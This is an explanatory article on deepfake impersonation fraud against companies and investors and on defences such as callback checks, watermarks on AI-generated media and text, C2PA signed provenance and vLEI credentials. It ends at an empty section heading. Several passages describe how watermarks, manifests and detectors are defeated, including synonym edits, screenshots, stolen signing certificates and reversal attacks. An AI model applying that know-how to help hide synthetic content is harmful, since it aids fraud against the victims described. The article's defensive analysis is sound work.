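Fraudsters can do without the lawyer if they fake enough colleagues, as they did in the best-known earlier loss. In January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message, apparently from the firm's UK-based chief financial officer, about a secret transaction. The employee suspected phishing, but stopped worrying after joining a video meeting with people who looked and sounded like the chief financial officer and several colleagues.

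The employee then made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million (about $25.6 million) to five Hong Kong bank accounts. The fraud was discovered only when the employee contacted head office. Hong Kong police described the case in February 2024 without naming the company, and said everyone else in the meeting was fake. Arup confirmed in May that it was the victim.

The employee noticed the right warning sign and, in a sense, checked it, but did so in a meeting that the fraudsters had set up. The extra faces, like the New York lawyer, made one person's claim look like several people's. Calling the finance chief on a number from the company directory before the first transfer would almost certainly have ended the fraud.

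According to the police, the fraudsters had prepared the fake participants in advance from public footage, and the figures on screen mostly gave instructions rather than conversing. An unexpected question might therefore have exposed them. Such a question is not a reliable test now, since workers in the scam compounds that Gressel and colleagues studied described live calls with swapped faces.

In a separate case, the U.S. Department of Justice alleges that senior staff of a telecommunications company used the same technique inside the company. They allegedly had an American subsidiary pay a departed employee's salary for almost five years into an account they controlled. When the human resources department in Malaysia asked for an exit interview, the staff allegedly recruited an impostor. Human resources then asked for a video call, and the impostor allegedly used an AI program to appear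 with the departed employee's face.

### Two attempts that failed

In July 2024 an executive at the carmaker Ferrari received WhatsApp messages that appeared to come from the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. Bloomberg reported that they came from an unfamiliar number and concerned a large acquisition, for which a lawyer would send a non-disclosure agreement. In a phone call afterwards, the caller spoke with Vigna's southern Italian accent and said he was using a different number because the deal was so sensitive.

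The executive noticed that the caller's intonation was slightly mechanical and asked for the title of a book that Vigna had recommended a few days earlier. The caller hung up. Better software would have removed the odd intonation, but the question would have worked even against a perfect voice clone, because no recording of Vigna's voice contained the answer.

The other attempt got much closer to succeeding. In October 2024, Edelson reports, an employee at a major New York investment firm received a message from someone posing as the chief executive. It described a confidential deal and asked the employee to sign a non-disclosure agreement and contact a lawyer at a prominent firm. The employee complied and authorised a transfer of $2.85 million, which the investment firm's operations department stopped at the last moment. Edelson tells this story alongside the indictment, which suggests that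 prosecutors attribute the attempt to the same group, though he does not say so outright.

Edelson also doesn't explain what made the operations department suspicious. It could have been the new account, the size of the payment or something else. The people who stopped the transfer were reviewing a payment and had probably not spent the day talking to the supposed chief executive and his lawyer, so the fraudsters had no chance to persuade them.

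| Case | Channel | What the employee saw or heard | Check missing or made | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York indictment, 2024–26 (alleged) | Email, then phone or video call | The chief executive's voice, sometimes face, and a "lawyer" who confirmed the deal | Missing, as far as the public record shows: contact with the real executive or law firm | More than $129 million lost |
| Arup, January 2024 | Message, then video meeting | The finance chief and several colleagues on screen | Too late: the employee contacted head office after paying | HK$200 million lost |
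| Ferrari, July 2024 | WhatsApp, then phone call | The chief executive's voice | Made: a question only the real Vigna could answer | Caller hung up |
| New York investment firm, October 2024 | Message, then a "lawyer" | A request from the "chief executive" and a non-disclosure agreement | Made: the operations department stepped in | $2.85 million transfer stopped |

Two failed attempts are too few to rank the defences, and companies seldom publicise such attempts. However, neither check depended on how convincing the fake was.

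### Known executives and unknown advisers

The Ferrari executive could ask about the book because he and Vigna had talked before. Someone who meets an "adviser" in a WhatsApp group has no earlier conversation to ask about. She has never heard the real adviser's voice, so the fraudster doesn't need to clone it, and she would find the real adviser just as hard to recognise if he rang her.

A company has much more to work with, since it holds its executives' phone numbers and its staff can often walk over to someone's office. It can agree code phrases with its executives in advance, require staff to ring back on a known number, and insist that two people approve a payment to a new account. It can also apply these rules to the chief executive, which matters because the scheme relies on an employee's reluctance to question the boss. Palmer observes that an employee may find it hard to refuse a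 request from someone so senior. Citing a rule is easier than telling the caller you doubt them.

A strange request also stands out against a company's usual habits. The Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Fraudsters allegedly used AI to impersonate CEOs* advises staff to consider whether such a request fits how their organisation normally works, and whether senior people usually contact them at all. A new investor can't make that comparison because she doesn't know how advisers normally find clients, and she is learning about it from the fraudsters.

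Most of this knowledge is spread across the company rather than held by the employee who takes the call. An accounts clerk in a hospital system with thousands of staff may have heard the chief executive only in recorded speeches. She is protected if she can ask a colleague, so the instruction to keep quiet does more damage than a good voice clone, because it leaves her nearly as isolated as the investor.

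She might have tested the chief executive, whom her company knows, but the lawyer she is sent to is a stranger to her, just as the "adviser" is to the investor. Like the investor, she can check by finding the firm's number herself and asking for the lawyer by name. According to Greig, the US attorney in Manhattan said that the defendants impersonated real people, so a call to the real firm should have reached someone who had never heard of the deal.

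Shared knowledge has limits as a check, because a fraudster who has broken into an executive's email may know what the executive and the employee have discussed, and a dishonest insider may know the code phrase. In the telecommunications case, the alleged fraudsters were senior staff, who could have coached their impostor on almost anything the human resources department was likely to ask.

An individual can have some of a company's advantages. A client who has dealt with the same adviser for six years has old statements with the firm's number on them, remembers their conversations and could agree on a code phrase at their next meeting. Her position is closer to the Ferrari executive's than to that of someone who joined an investment group last week.

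## Marking synthetic content

To mark synthetic content, the company whose software generates a voice, picture or paragraph attaches a sign that AI made it, which people or machines can look for later. The sign is meant to be a clue that does not depend on how good the fake is, unlike the Ferrari caller's slightly mechanical voice.

The mark may be a visible label, metadata stored in the file, or a watermark hidden in the content. A picture may lose its marks before it reaches the victim if people have uploaded, compressed, screenshotted and forwarded it.

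### Visible labels

A visible label is a logo or caption on a picture or video, and an audible label is a spoken notice in a recording. The maker of an AI generator can add the label automatically, as OpenAI did with Sora videos. For still images, OpenAI adds a label only if the user asks for one in the prompt. A social media platform can also show its own label next to a post.

Anyone can read a label without special software, and a label on the picture itself survives screenshots and re-encoding. But a fraudster can crop it out or paint over it. Young and colleagues say that even novices can do this easily, and cite reports that many tools for removing Sora's label appeared online in October 2025. A platform's own label is even easier to lose because it is part of the page, so a copy of the video doesn't include it. On a phone call, the label would have to be spoken, and a fraudster would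 remove it.

Labels are more useful to people who aren't trying to deceive anyone. An adviser who sends her Polish clients a dubbed market update, for example, can label it so that they don't later feel tricked. Young and colleagues see visible labels as valuable mainly in such non-malicious cases, where they can help make disclosure normal.

### Metadata

"Made by AI" metadata is a record stored in the file alongside the picture or sound. The generator's software writes a C2PA manifest recording that AI made the file and signs it with the company's private key.

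OpenAI began attaching provenance records to DALL·E 3 images in 2024, according to its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) describes the same practice for image files that Claude models produce. Both companies offer public tools for checking files.

A manifest can hold far more information than a label, including when software made the file and what edits followed, and forging one requires a trusted signer's key. But manifests are easily lost, and OpenAI lists uploads, downloads, format changes, resizing and screenshots among the things that can strip or break them. A screenshot lacks the original's manifest because it is a new file.

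Even if the generator behind the pictures of Andrew Bailey fighting Nigel Farage had attached a signed record marking them as AI-made, the fraudsters could have posted screenshots without it, and the platform might have stripped it from the originals. Anyone who received an intact file would have had to save it and find the right tool to check it, which is a lot to expect of someone scrolling past an advert. Someone on a live call would have no file to check.

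### Watermarks in pictures and sound

An imperceptible watermark is embedded in an image's pixels or a recording's sound wave. One simple method for images uses a secret key to generate a pattern of lighter and darker points, too faint to see, and adds it to the whole picture. A decoder that knows the pattern can still find it after compression has blurred much of the image, because it combines evidence from a million pixels. Commercial systems such as Google DeepMind's SynthID use neural networks to do something similar.

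OpenAI added SynthID watermarks to its images in May 2026 and to audio at the end of July. A watermark usually holds little information, perhaps only a reference number, but that number can lead to a stored copy of the full manifest. Young and colleagues recommend combining watermarks and manifests this way so that a checking tool can recover the manifest after a platform has stripped it.

Watermarks survive screenshots better than metadata does, but a determined person can still remove them. Young and colleagues cite research in which removal was nearly perfect and barely reduced image or audio quality. They expect sophisticated attackers to defeat even the best current methods.

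Ordinary handling can also make a mark unreadable. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) defines a mark's durability as the chance that a tool can still read it after the processing it undergoes on its actual route, given that the tool could read it at the start. Durability on one route doesn't predict durability on another, so a test on compressed photographs can't show whether a mark in a cloned voice would remain readable after passing through a messaging app or a telephone network.

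The watermark is especially hard to preserve over phone lines, because a traditional line discards the highest and lowest frequencies and compresses the rest. OpenAI's announcement gives no figure for how often the watermark survives a call. Even if it did survive, someone would have to check for it. OpenAI's public tool checks uploaded audio files, so the accounts clerk would need a recording of the call before she paid. OpenAI also lets organisations build the check into their own systems, so a bank or phone company could in principle run it on recorded calls, but it would detect only audio made with OpenAI's tools.

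| Mark | Who adds it | How to read it | After a screenshot | After re-encoding | Over a phone line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible label | Generator's maker, user or platform | By eye | Remains if it was on the picture and nobody cropped it | Remains | Only possible as a spoken notice |
| Metadata | Generator's software | Checking tool | Gone | Often gone | No file to carry it |
| Imperceptible watermark | Generator's software | Detector with the right key | Often remains | Often remains | Uncertain |

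### How a text watermark works

People copy a chatbot's words without copying any file, so a mark that survives copying has to be in the choice of words. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) describes a simple method for adding one.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a score. Before each choice, the watermarking software feeds a secret key and the preceding text into a random number generator. It uses the output to put a fraction γ (gamma) of the vocabulary on a "green" list and the rest on a "red" list. It then adds a small bonus to the score of every green token, and the model chooses as usual.

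The lists change from one token to the next, so the text doesn't visibly favour particular words. The bonus makes the model pick green words more often than it would by chance when several words fit equally well, but it has almost no effect when only one word fits, as after "2 + 2 =".

A detector with the same key can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens. In text that a person wrote, each token has a probability γ of being green. A passage of T tokens should therefore contain about γT green ones, with a standard deviation of √(Tγ(1−γ)). If the detector finds g green tokens, it calculates:

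z = (g − γT)/√(Tγ(1−γ))

The z-score is the number of standard deviations by which the count of tokens favored by the watermark exceeds what chance would produce. With a threshold of 4, about 3 in 100,000 unmarked passages would trigger a false alarm, according to *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023).

For example, let γ be 0.25, suppose that 40% of the words in marked text are green, and treat each word as one token:

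- **200 words:** 80 are green, when chance predicts 50. The standard deviation is 6.12, so z = 30/6.12, or about 4.9, and the detector reports a watermark.
- **25 words:** 10 are green, when chance predicts 6.25. The standard deviation is 2.17, so z = 3.75/2.17, or about 1.7, and the detector reports nothing.

The short and long messages have the same share of green words, but the short one gives the detector too little evidence. At this share, the z-score reaches 4 at about 133 words.

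Lowering the threshold to catch the short message would cause too many false alarms. About 7% of 25-word messages written by people contain ten or more green words by chance, and the detector would wrongly flag them. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) also notes that the z-score is imprecise for short texts and produces more false alarms than expected. In the 25-word example, a z above 4 requires at least 15 green words. An exact calculation puts the chance of this in unmarked text at about 2 in 10,000, roughly seven times the nominal rate.

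### The watermarks now in use

Google has marked text in Gemini's consumer products since 2024 with a method called SynthID-Text, according to *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026). Anthropic uses a version of it in Claude models released since 2 August 2026 and has been adding it to older ones. When several words would do, a model normally picks one using a random number. These systems derive that number from the key and the preceding words, instead of giving green words a bonus. The text remains as varied as before, but someone with the key can check whether the word choices match it.

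OpenAI announced its own method, textGrain, in October. *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026) describes it as a cross between the green-list idea and an approach that leaves the model's word probabilities undistorted. This combination produces a weaker signal.

OpenAI has published some results for its text watermark. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that OpenAI's detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token psychology passages (roughly 150 English words each) and 95% of 400-token ones, with a target of one false alarm per hundred unmarked texts. Detection was substantially lower for mathematics, where a writer has less choice of words.

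Editing makes watermarks much harder to detect. For 400-token texts, OpenAI reported that replacing 10% of the words with synonyms cut detection from 92% to 66%, and replacing 25% cut it to 17% (정, 2026). Anthropic had published no rates for false alarms or missed watermarks when The Next Web (2026) covered its watermark in August.

Outsiders struggle to tell whether a model marks its text at all. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) spent a week in September probing Claude without the secret key. He repeatedly made the model choose among four words, varied the text just before the choice, and looked for preferences that shifted with that text. A published test detected no watermark in ten attempts on a model that Anthropic says it marks.

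A redesigned test did find a shift on the marked model and none on two others then thought to be unmarked. But the marked model refused 44% of the requests, and refused some versions more than others, so the result was inconclusive under rules fixed in advance. When Anthropic later marked the other two models, one of them began to show a shift of the same size. A watermark is therefore the most likely explanation, but most people will have to rely on the provider to confirm it.

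### What this means for scam chats

Scam chat messages are usually short, and a detector that examines them one at a time will miss nearly all of them. In the worked example, only about 3% of marked 25-word messages would contain the 15 green words needed to pass the threshold. The EU's code of practice on marking, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the law, also excludes texts under 200 tokens from its marking rules, according to the United Nations University (UNU).

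The mark is easier to detect if the whole conversation is tested together. Eight 25-word messages total 200 words, which brings z back to about 4.9. Fraudsters who befriend a target for weeks send far more than that, most of it before they ask for money. A week of chat written entirely by a marked model could therefore well be detectable.

Scam workers also use chatbots to polish and translate what they type themselves, so real chats can mix human and model wording. Anthropic says that Claude's translations carry its watermark, because the model chooses every word, but that light proofreading may leave too little to detect. If the model writes half the words and the worker the other half, the green share in the example falls to 32.5%, and the detector needs about 530 words instead of 133.

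The test also requires someone who has both the messages and a detector. The investor has the whole conversation but no detector. OpenAI gives approved researchers and expert organisations access to its detector, and Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes a private preview for bodies such as regulators, police forces and fact-checkers. WhatsApp encrypts chats from end to end, so it can't scan them on its servers. A police force could test a victim's messages, but probably only after she had reported the loss.

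OpenAI cites the risk of missed marks and false alarms as a reason to keep detectors private, and Young and colleagues warn that attackers can use a public decoder to learn what defeats it. But each company's detector finds only that company's mark, so even an investigator with access would have to try several. The European Commission (2026) assessed text-marking methods against five requirements, one of which is a check that works across providers.

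A positive result would show only that a particular company's model probably wrote or edited the messages. It wouldn't lead police to the sender, because Anthropic's watermark contains no information about the user, and OpenAI's detector doesn't identify users.

### The fraudster chooses the tool

All of these marks depend on the company that makes the generator. Fraudsters benefit from unmarked content, so they have good reason to choose a generator that doesn't add marks, or to remove them.

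Tools that don't mark their output are easy to find. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes capable image generators, such as Alibaba's Qwen-Image 2.1, that people can download and run on their own machines. Young and colleagues mention DeepFaceLive, a program on GitHub that swaps faces during video calls from an ordinary PC. Any mark added by software like this depends on code that the user controls.

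The usual reply is that most offenders are not technically ambitious and will use whatever is convenient. The evidence supports this for text, since the scam workers Gressel and colleagues asked about AI all used ChatGPT. They had no obvious reason to set up their own model.

But OpenAI's text watermark is on by default only for eligible ChatGPT and Codex users in the EU. The compounds in the study were in Southeast Asia. Their workers chose the convenient commercial tool, as the argument predicts, but text they generated with ChatGPT there today would still carry no watermark. Anthropic applies its own mark worldwide.

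There is much less evidence about faked faces and voices, and prosecutors in the New York case did not identify the tools used. A gang expecting millions from one phone call can justify putting more effort into its software than a worker polishing a text message.

Commercial voice and video companies are committing to marking their output. By 18 November 2026, 103 organisations had signed the part of the EU's code that covers AI system providers, according to the European Commission (2026). They include Synthesia, which makes video avatars, and Resemble.ai, which makes synthetic voices. These commitments leave fewer convenient tools that produce unmarked clips, though a signature doesn't prove that every clip is marked.

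The evidence on convenience also comes from a period when using marked material had no consequences for offenders. If banks or platforms began blocking it, some fraudsters would switch tools or pass their text through a second model, while others would not bother or would make mistakes. Marking is therefore likely to catch careless offenders for longer than well-organised ones, who probably account for a large share of the money stolen.

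Marks could probably do most against scam adverts on platforms, which can read a file before anyone sees it. But a fake advert may carry no mark, lose its mark before the platform checks, or go unlabelled even if the mark survives. As an invented example, suppose 60% of fake adverts come from tools that mark their output, 70% of those marks survive until the platform checks, and the platform reads and displays half of the surviving marks. Viewers would then see a label on 21% of the fake adverts. Few independent tests measure how often platforms label marked uploads. Platforms could not block every marked advert, since honest advertisers also use AI, but they could give closer scrutiny to marked adverts that show a central bank governor or a well-known investor.

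### Detectors, when there is no mark

If a file has no mark, the remaining technical option is detection software. OpenAI and Anthropic both say that the absence of a mark proves nothing, so anyone checking a careful fraudster's material will end up using detection software.

Image detectors are less accurate on unfamiliar material. In published results compiled by Jia and colleagues, a detector called CoDA scored between 96% and 98% on three standard benchmarks, but 91% on images from unfamiliar generators and 78% on unfamiliar subject matter. Another detector, DRCT, scored 90% overall on a different test but 64% on images that had been captured a second time, for example by photographing a screen. Scam images also tend to come from new generators and to have been copied several times.

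Text detectors have improved greatly. Those from companies such as Pangram look for habits of phrasing and need no key. In one large test, Pangram's detector made almost no errors, even on passages of 50 words or fewer, which makes it more promising than a watermark for single chat messages. However, the test did not include scam chats, where workers mix their own words with the model's.

### Laws that require marking

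Since August 2026, many AI companies in Europe and California have been legally required to mark synthetic content. Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output in machine-readable form, as far as technically feasible. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) explains that the duty applied to new systems from 2 August 2026, while a July amendment gave systems already on the market until 2 December, so it now covers both. Companies that fail to comply face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

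| Rule | Who has the duty | What they must do | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | Providers of generative AI | Mark output in machine-readable form | 2 August 2026 for new systems; 2 December 2026 for existing ones |
| EU AI Act, disclosure duty | People and firms using AI to make deepfakes | Disclose that the content is artificial | 2 August 2026 |
| California AI Transparency Act | Providers of generative AI | Attach a hidden mark, offer users a visible one, and publish a detection tool | August 2026 |
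| California AI Transparency Act | Large online platforms | Detect standard provenance data and show it to users | January 2027 |
| California AI Transparency Act | Sites that host AI systems | Not knowingly offer systems that fail to mark their output | January 2027 |
| China's deep synthesis rules | Providers of AI generation and editing services | Mark content, and label it conspicuously where it could mislead | January 2023 |

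In September 2025, China added more detailed rules that require both visible labels and labels in a file's metadata. South Korea has required providers to disclose AI-generated output since January 2026.

Most of these duties fall on companies, but a few formally apply to fraudsters too. Cobalt, another law firm, notes that the EU Act requires those who use AI to create deepfakes to disclose it clearly. This seems to cover someone who publishes a fake video of a fund manager. China's rules forbid individuals as well as organisations to delete, alter or hide the labels. Either rule seems unlikely to deter someone who already risks years in prison for fraud and often operates from another country.

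Even on paper, the EU's disclosure rule for text largely excludes scam chats, because the supposed adviser sends them privately. The rule generally covers only text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg.

California's hosting rule comes closest to addressing the fraudster's choice of tool. From January 2027, a site that offers AI systems for download may not knowingly include one that leaves its output unmarked. The Act also requires marks to be permanent or extremely hard to remove where feasible, but Young and colleagues consider this beyond present technology. The rule also does not affect copies people have already downloaded.

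## Signing authentic content

Signatures on genuine content depend on the firm the client already deals with, which has a strong reason to cooperate, whereas marks on AI-made content depend on the company whose software the fraudster uses.

The main standard for signed media is C2PA, developed by the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group whose members include Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. As a hypothetical example of the process, rumours spread online that a brokerage has frozen withdrawals, and the firm publishes a ninety-second video in which its chief executive denies it.

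### Making the signed file

The firm's communications team films the statement, trims it and adds captions in editing software that supports C2PA. When the team exports the finished video, the software builds a manifest out of assertions, which are individual statements about the file. LF Decentralized Trust (2025) lists the usual kinds. For this video they might be:

| Assertion | What it would contain here |
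|---|---|
| Capture details | The make and model of the camera |
| Actions | Trimming, adding captions |
| Ingredients | The original footage and the firm's logo |
| Thumbnail | A small picture of one frame |
| Content hash | A hash of the finished video |

C2PA's *Human and Organizational Identity Recommendation* separates "created" assertions, which the software makes itself, from "gathered" ones, which it only passes on. If the software trims a clip, it can record that edit as a created assertion. If someone types in that the speaker is the chief executive, the software can't verify this, so it should pass the statement on as a gathered assertion.

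The manifest will be stored inside the video file, and a file can't in practice contain a hash of itself, so the software skips the bytes reserved for the manifest when it calculates the content hash. The standard calls these skipped bytes an exclusion range. Software may also exclude other parts of the file, such as location data.

Next, the software hashes each assertion and lists those hashes in a summary, the claim, which it signs. Changing one frame of the video changes the content hash. If someone then replaces the content hash in the assertion, the hash of that assertion no longer matches the claim, and if they correct the claim, the signature fails.

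Finally, the software attaches a certificate for its signing key and embeds the whole manifest in the file. It can also have an independent timestamping authority countersign the signature to record when it existed. The firm can add a watermark as a backup in case someone removes the manifest.

### What happens on upload

The brokerage's own website can offer the exact file that the software signed. A social media platform usually can't, because it re-encodes each video into several sizes for different screens. The new versions look the same but contain different bytes, so they no longer match the content hash in the original manifest.

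A platform that wanted to preserve the record could sign a new manifest for its own version and list the brokerage's video as an ingredient. According to C2PA, a viewer can't recheck an ingredient's hash because the viewer doesn't have the original data. The platform has to check the ingredient on arrival and record the result. The client would then rely on the platform's check as well as the brokerage's signature.

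Platforms often do much less than this. Sean Goedecke, a blogger, reports that sending a signed image as a Facebook message and downloading it again strips the manifest. He also points out that a manifest adds tens or hundreds of kilobytes to each file, which is costly for a company that stores billions of files.

Young and colleagues followed one AI-made image with Content Credentials across several platforms. LinkedIn displayed the Content Credentials icon automatically, and users could click it for details. In their examples from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, labels appeared after the uploader chose to disclose the use of AI. Such a label doesn't help the brokerage show that its video is real.

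The California law described earlier may improve matters. From January 2027, large platforms must display provenance data and, as far as technically feasible, retain it. From 2028, makers of cameras and recorders sold in the state must give users the option to add such data at capture.

### What the viewer's tool checks

A client who has the signed file can open it in a checking tool. The steps below combine the account in Young and colleagues with *SSL at the CAI OTS Forum 2026*, a page from the certificate vendor SSL.com:

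1. The tool finds the manifest, hashes the video and compares the result with the hash in the manifest.
2. It checks the signature on the claim, using the public key in the certificate.
3. It follows the chain of certificates up to an issuer on its trust list. C2PA's own list went live in January 2026.
4. It asks the issuer whether it has revoked the certificate.
5. It uses the timestamp to confirm when the software signed, since a certificate is valid only for a limited period.

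*Origin Lens* (Loth, Conceicao Rosario et al., 2026) describes a phone app that checks a 12-megapixel still image in under half a second. The app shows green for a valid manifest from a trusted issuer and red for a hash mismatch or a broken certificate chain. It shows orange in several cases, including a missing manifest or an expired certificate, and purple when the file's records point to AI.

The colour a client saw for the brokerage's video would depend on which copy they had. The file from the firm's website would be green. A copy whose manifest the platform had stripped would be orange, and so would an unsigned deepfake. If a platform re-encoded the genuine video but left the old manifest attached, it would be red, the colour a client would expect for a forgery.

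### Naming the firm and the chief executive

Even the green result doesn't prove that the video came from the brokerage. Since version 2.0, C2PA has focused on identifying the application, service or device that made the manifest, so a valid signature may show only that well-known editing software exported the file. A fraudster can buy the same software.

To identify people and organisations, C2PA refers users to the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG), which publishes an addition to the manifest called an identity assertion. Under CAWG's *Identity Assertion*, the named party signs a short list of hashes that point to other assertions in the same manifest, which ties its signature to that particular file. The brokerage's video would then carry two signatures, one from the software and one from the brokerage, and a tool can check them separately.

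The Content Authenticity Initiative, which publishes free software for Content Credentials, explains that a large organisation can put its name in an identity assertion by signing with its own certificate. An individual can instead use an identity claims aggregator, a third party that checks evidence such as official identity documents, social media accounts or professional accreditations. This could suit an independent adviser with no corporate certificate.

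A fraudster could set up an aggregator too. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Using the CAWG identity assertion* warns that a valid signature shows only who controls the aggregator's key, and that anybody can create one kind of issuer identity. The initiative's software therefore rejects every aggregator that isn't on an explicit list, and somebody has to decide who belongs on it.

The IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, keeps a list of verified publishers for signed media. It vets each publisher, a certificate issuer supplies the certificate, and the IPTC adds that certificate to the list. Finance has no well-known equivalent, although regulators already keep registers of the firms that such a list would need to include.

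An organisational certificate also names only the firm. To show that a particular person holds a particular role there, the brokerage could use a verifiable legal entity identifier (vLEI), a digital credential that software can check cryptographically. The vLEI is a version of the legal entity identifier, a 20-character code that identifies a company in financial transactions. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) oversees the identifier.

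GLEIF's *Expanding vLEI Ecosystem* (2025) describes two kinds of credential for people, one for official roles, such as chief executive, and one for functional roles, which might include a spokesperson. According to GLEIF (2024), an international standard has covered the vLEI since October 2024. If the chief executive signed the video with an official-role credential, a client could learn that the person holding that role had approved it, and would have little need to recognise the face.

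vLEIs and Content Credentials don't yet fit together neatly, and people are still working on connecting them. *Creator Assertions*, the working group's page at the Decentralized Identity Foundation, lists a vLEI task force that meets every two weeks.

Neither system establishes that a regulator has authorised the firm. The sham advisory firms Bluesky Eagle and Wisdom Capital, which allegedly filed false forms with the SEC, might well have passed a check limited to whether a company existed and who its officers were.

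### Financial firms that sign

Few banks, brokers or regulators appear to sign their public videos, even though scammers impersonate all three.

The clearest example in finance is GLEIF's annual report. GLEIF has signed it with vLEIs since 2021, according to Finextra, a financial technology news site. The chief executive and the board's chair signed the whole report, while the chief financial officer and the auditors signed particular parts. Biometric Update's *AI-generated fraud accelerates push for cryptographic organizational identity* says that ordinary digital signatures can't assign sections to roles in this way.

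That demonstration is useful, but GLEIF runs the system it was demonstrating. Kech (2026), in *Who Stands Behind the Document*, argues for the system by asking how a recipient can know which organisation produced a document and whether the signer had the authority to sign. An accounts clerk should ask the same questions about a lawyer's letter, but Kech is GLEIF's chief executive and has an interest in promoting the system. GLEIF has the same interest, and its *Transforming Organizational Identity in 2025 and Beyond* claims that vLEIs counter deepfake fraud without giving a measured reduction in fraud to support this.

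### Sixty ways a check can turn out

A file may be passed along many times before anyone checks it, and the evidence attached to it can start to conflict. Young and colleagues examined what happens when a file's maker uses a manifest, a watermark and a fingerprint together as safeguards. A fingerprint is a "soft" hash that changes only slightly when the content does, so a tool can search a database for similar files.

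They listed 60 combinations of results that attacks and errors could produce. Only 20 gave high confidence that the file was the one the signer had signed and that the signed statements were unchanged. Sorting their list by the state of the manifest shows where the 20 come from:

| Manifest attached to the file | Combinations | High confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Present, and its hash matches the file | 16 | 16 |
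| Present, but its hash does not match | 22 | 2 |
| Absent | 22 | 2 |
| Total | 60 | 20 |

The 20 high-confidence combinations fall into two scenarios. Either the attached manifest is valid and its hash matches the file, or the watermark leads to a stored manifest whose hash matches the file. Adding a fingerprint never raises a combination to high confidence, and the researchers recommend using fingerprints for manual investigation instead.

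These counts, such as 20 out of 60, don't measure the share of files that would pass. The researchers expect most files to have no usable evidence until more people adopt C2PA.

Both scenarios require an exact hash match, which the brokerage's video loses when a platform re-encodes it. The watermark may survive and lead a tool to the right manifest, but the tool can't distinguish harmless compression from a changed sentence. Young and colleagues recommend that public tools consider showing only high-confidence results, so that people don't place too much trust in weak ones. Under that policy, many clients who checked the genuine video on social media would see no result.

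High confidence also has a narrow meaning. The researchers could vouch for the accuracy of the signed statements only when a trusted company, Microsoft in their example, had both generated and signed the file on its own secure servers. A video filmed in the brokerage's office doesn't meet that condition. The firm can protect its key by signing the finished video on a secure server, but the server can't verify what happened in front of the camera.

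The first scenario has a further gap. All 16 combinations with a matching manifest count as high confidence whatever the watermark check finds, and the researchers say a tool then has no need to look for a watermark. Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) show why it should in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*. They demonstrated files that had both a valid manifest asserting human authorship and a watermark identifying the image as AI-made. This "Integrity Clash", as they call it, is possible because neither check takes account of the other. A tool that checked only the manifest would miss it. Checking both and reporting any conflict would take little extra work, but there would be no conflict to report if a fraudster had also removed the watermark.

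### Reversing the evidence

Young and colleagues illustrate their two "reversal" attacks with still images, but both translate easily to the brokerage.

To discredit the brokerage's denial, an attacker takes a genuine still of the chief executive and uses an AI tool to alter something trivial, such as a patch of wall. The tool correctly records that AI modified the picture, but a crude checker reads the tool's watermark and labels the whole image as AI-made. Without forging anything, the attacker can then present that result as proof that the brokerage faked the denial.

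The proposed remedy is to show more than a yes or no. The manifest can include a thumbnail of the original picture and mark the region the tool edited, so a viewer can see that only the wall changed. The researchers also want platforms to preserve these details and let users download them. This should work well for a journalist, but an anxious client who has just seen the words "AI-generated" seems much less likely to check which part was edited.

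The opposite attack starts with a deepfake of the chief executive announcing that withdrawals really are frozen. The attacker removes the manifest and watermark, perhaps with a screen capture. The attacker then signs the result with a valid certificate stolen from someone's device and adds a statement that a camera captured it, so it passes every signature check.

Here the researchers rely mainly on up-to-date trust lists, which help only after someone reports the theft. A fraud that takes only an hour could be over before anyone notices it.

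In the longer term, they want to make signing keys harder to misuse. The owner of an ordinary PC can change any program on it, including the one that writes manifests, so signatures made there deserve the least trust. Phones are better protected because Android and iOS can report whether the expected software is running unmodified. Secure online services are the best protected. From version 2.3 of the standard, certificates can reflect these differences, but Young and colleagues found no guidance yet on how tools should explain them to the public.

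Identity assertions would limit the second attack in a way that better hardware would not. A certificate stolen from a photographer's camera would make the deepfake look like a camera recording, but it wouldn't add the brokerage's name. A tool that checked for the brokerage's signature would find none, so the fraudster would have to steal the firm's own key to pass.

A fraudster may skip all of this and paste a picture of the Content Credentials icon onto an advert. Young and colleagues offer little defence against that beyond teaching people what the real icon does when they click it.

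### The Nikon revocation

In 2025 a real camera signed an AI image, and the aftermath showed how slowly a revocation can take effect.

Nikon released firmware with C2PA signing for its Z6 III camera on 27 August 2025 and confirmed a fault on 4 September. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that the photographer Adam Horshack had found a way to use the multiple exposure mode to sign pictures the camera hadn't taken. He made an AI image of a pug flying an aeroplane, converted it to Nikon's raw file format, and used a second camera body to help make it pass for a genuine photograph. His Z6 III then signed the image with a key that had never left the camera.

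Nikon suspended the service and told users that it would invalidate the certificates it had issued. But cameras that already held a certificate could still sign images until their owners next connected them to Nikon's online service. More seriously, the available verification tools did not check for revoked certificates by default. When Horshack forced the check, his images failed, as they should. He asked the developers of one widely used tool to make the check automatic. heise's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* reported that Nikon could not fix the tools itself.

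Nikon also told honest photographers that the credentials on their existing pictures were no longer valid and couldn't serve as proof of origin. If a brokerage's signing key were stolen, revoking the certificate might likewise cast doubt on every genuine video the firm had signed. Reliable timestamps could reduce the damage by showing which signatures came before the theft.

Finextra claims that the vLEI avoids the delay because revoking a credential automatically notifies the applications that depend on it. The protocol should work this way, but it hasn't faced a public failure on the scale of Nikon's.

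### The April 2026 security analysis

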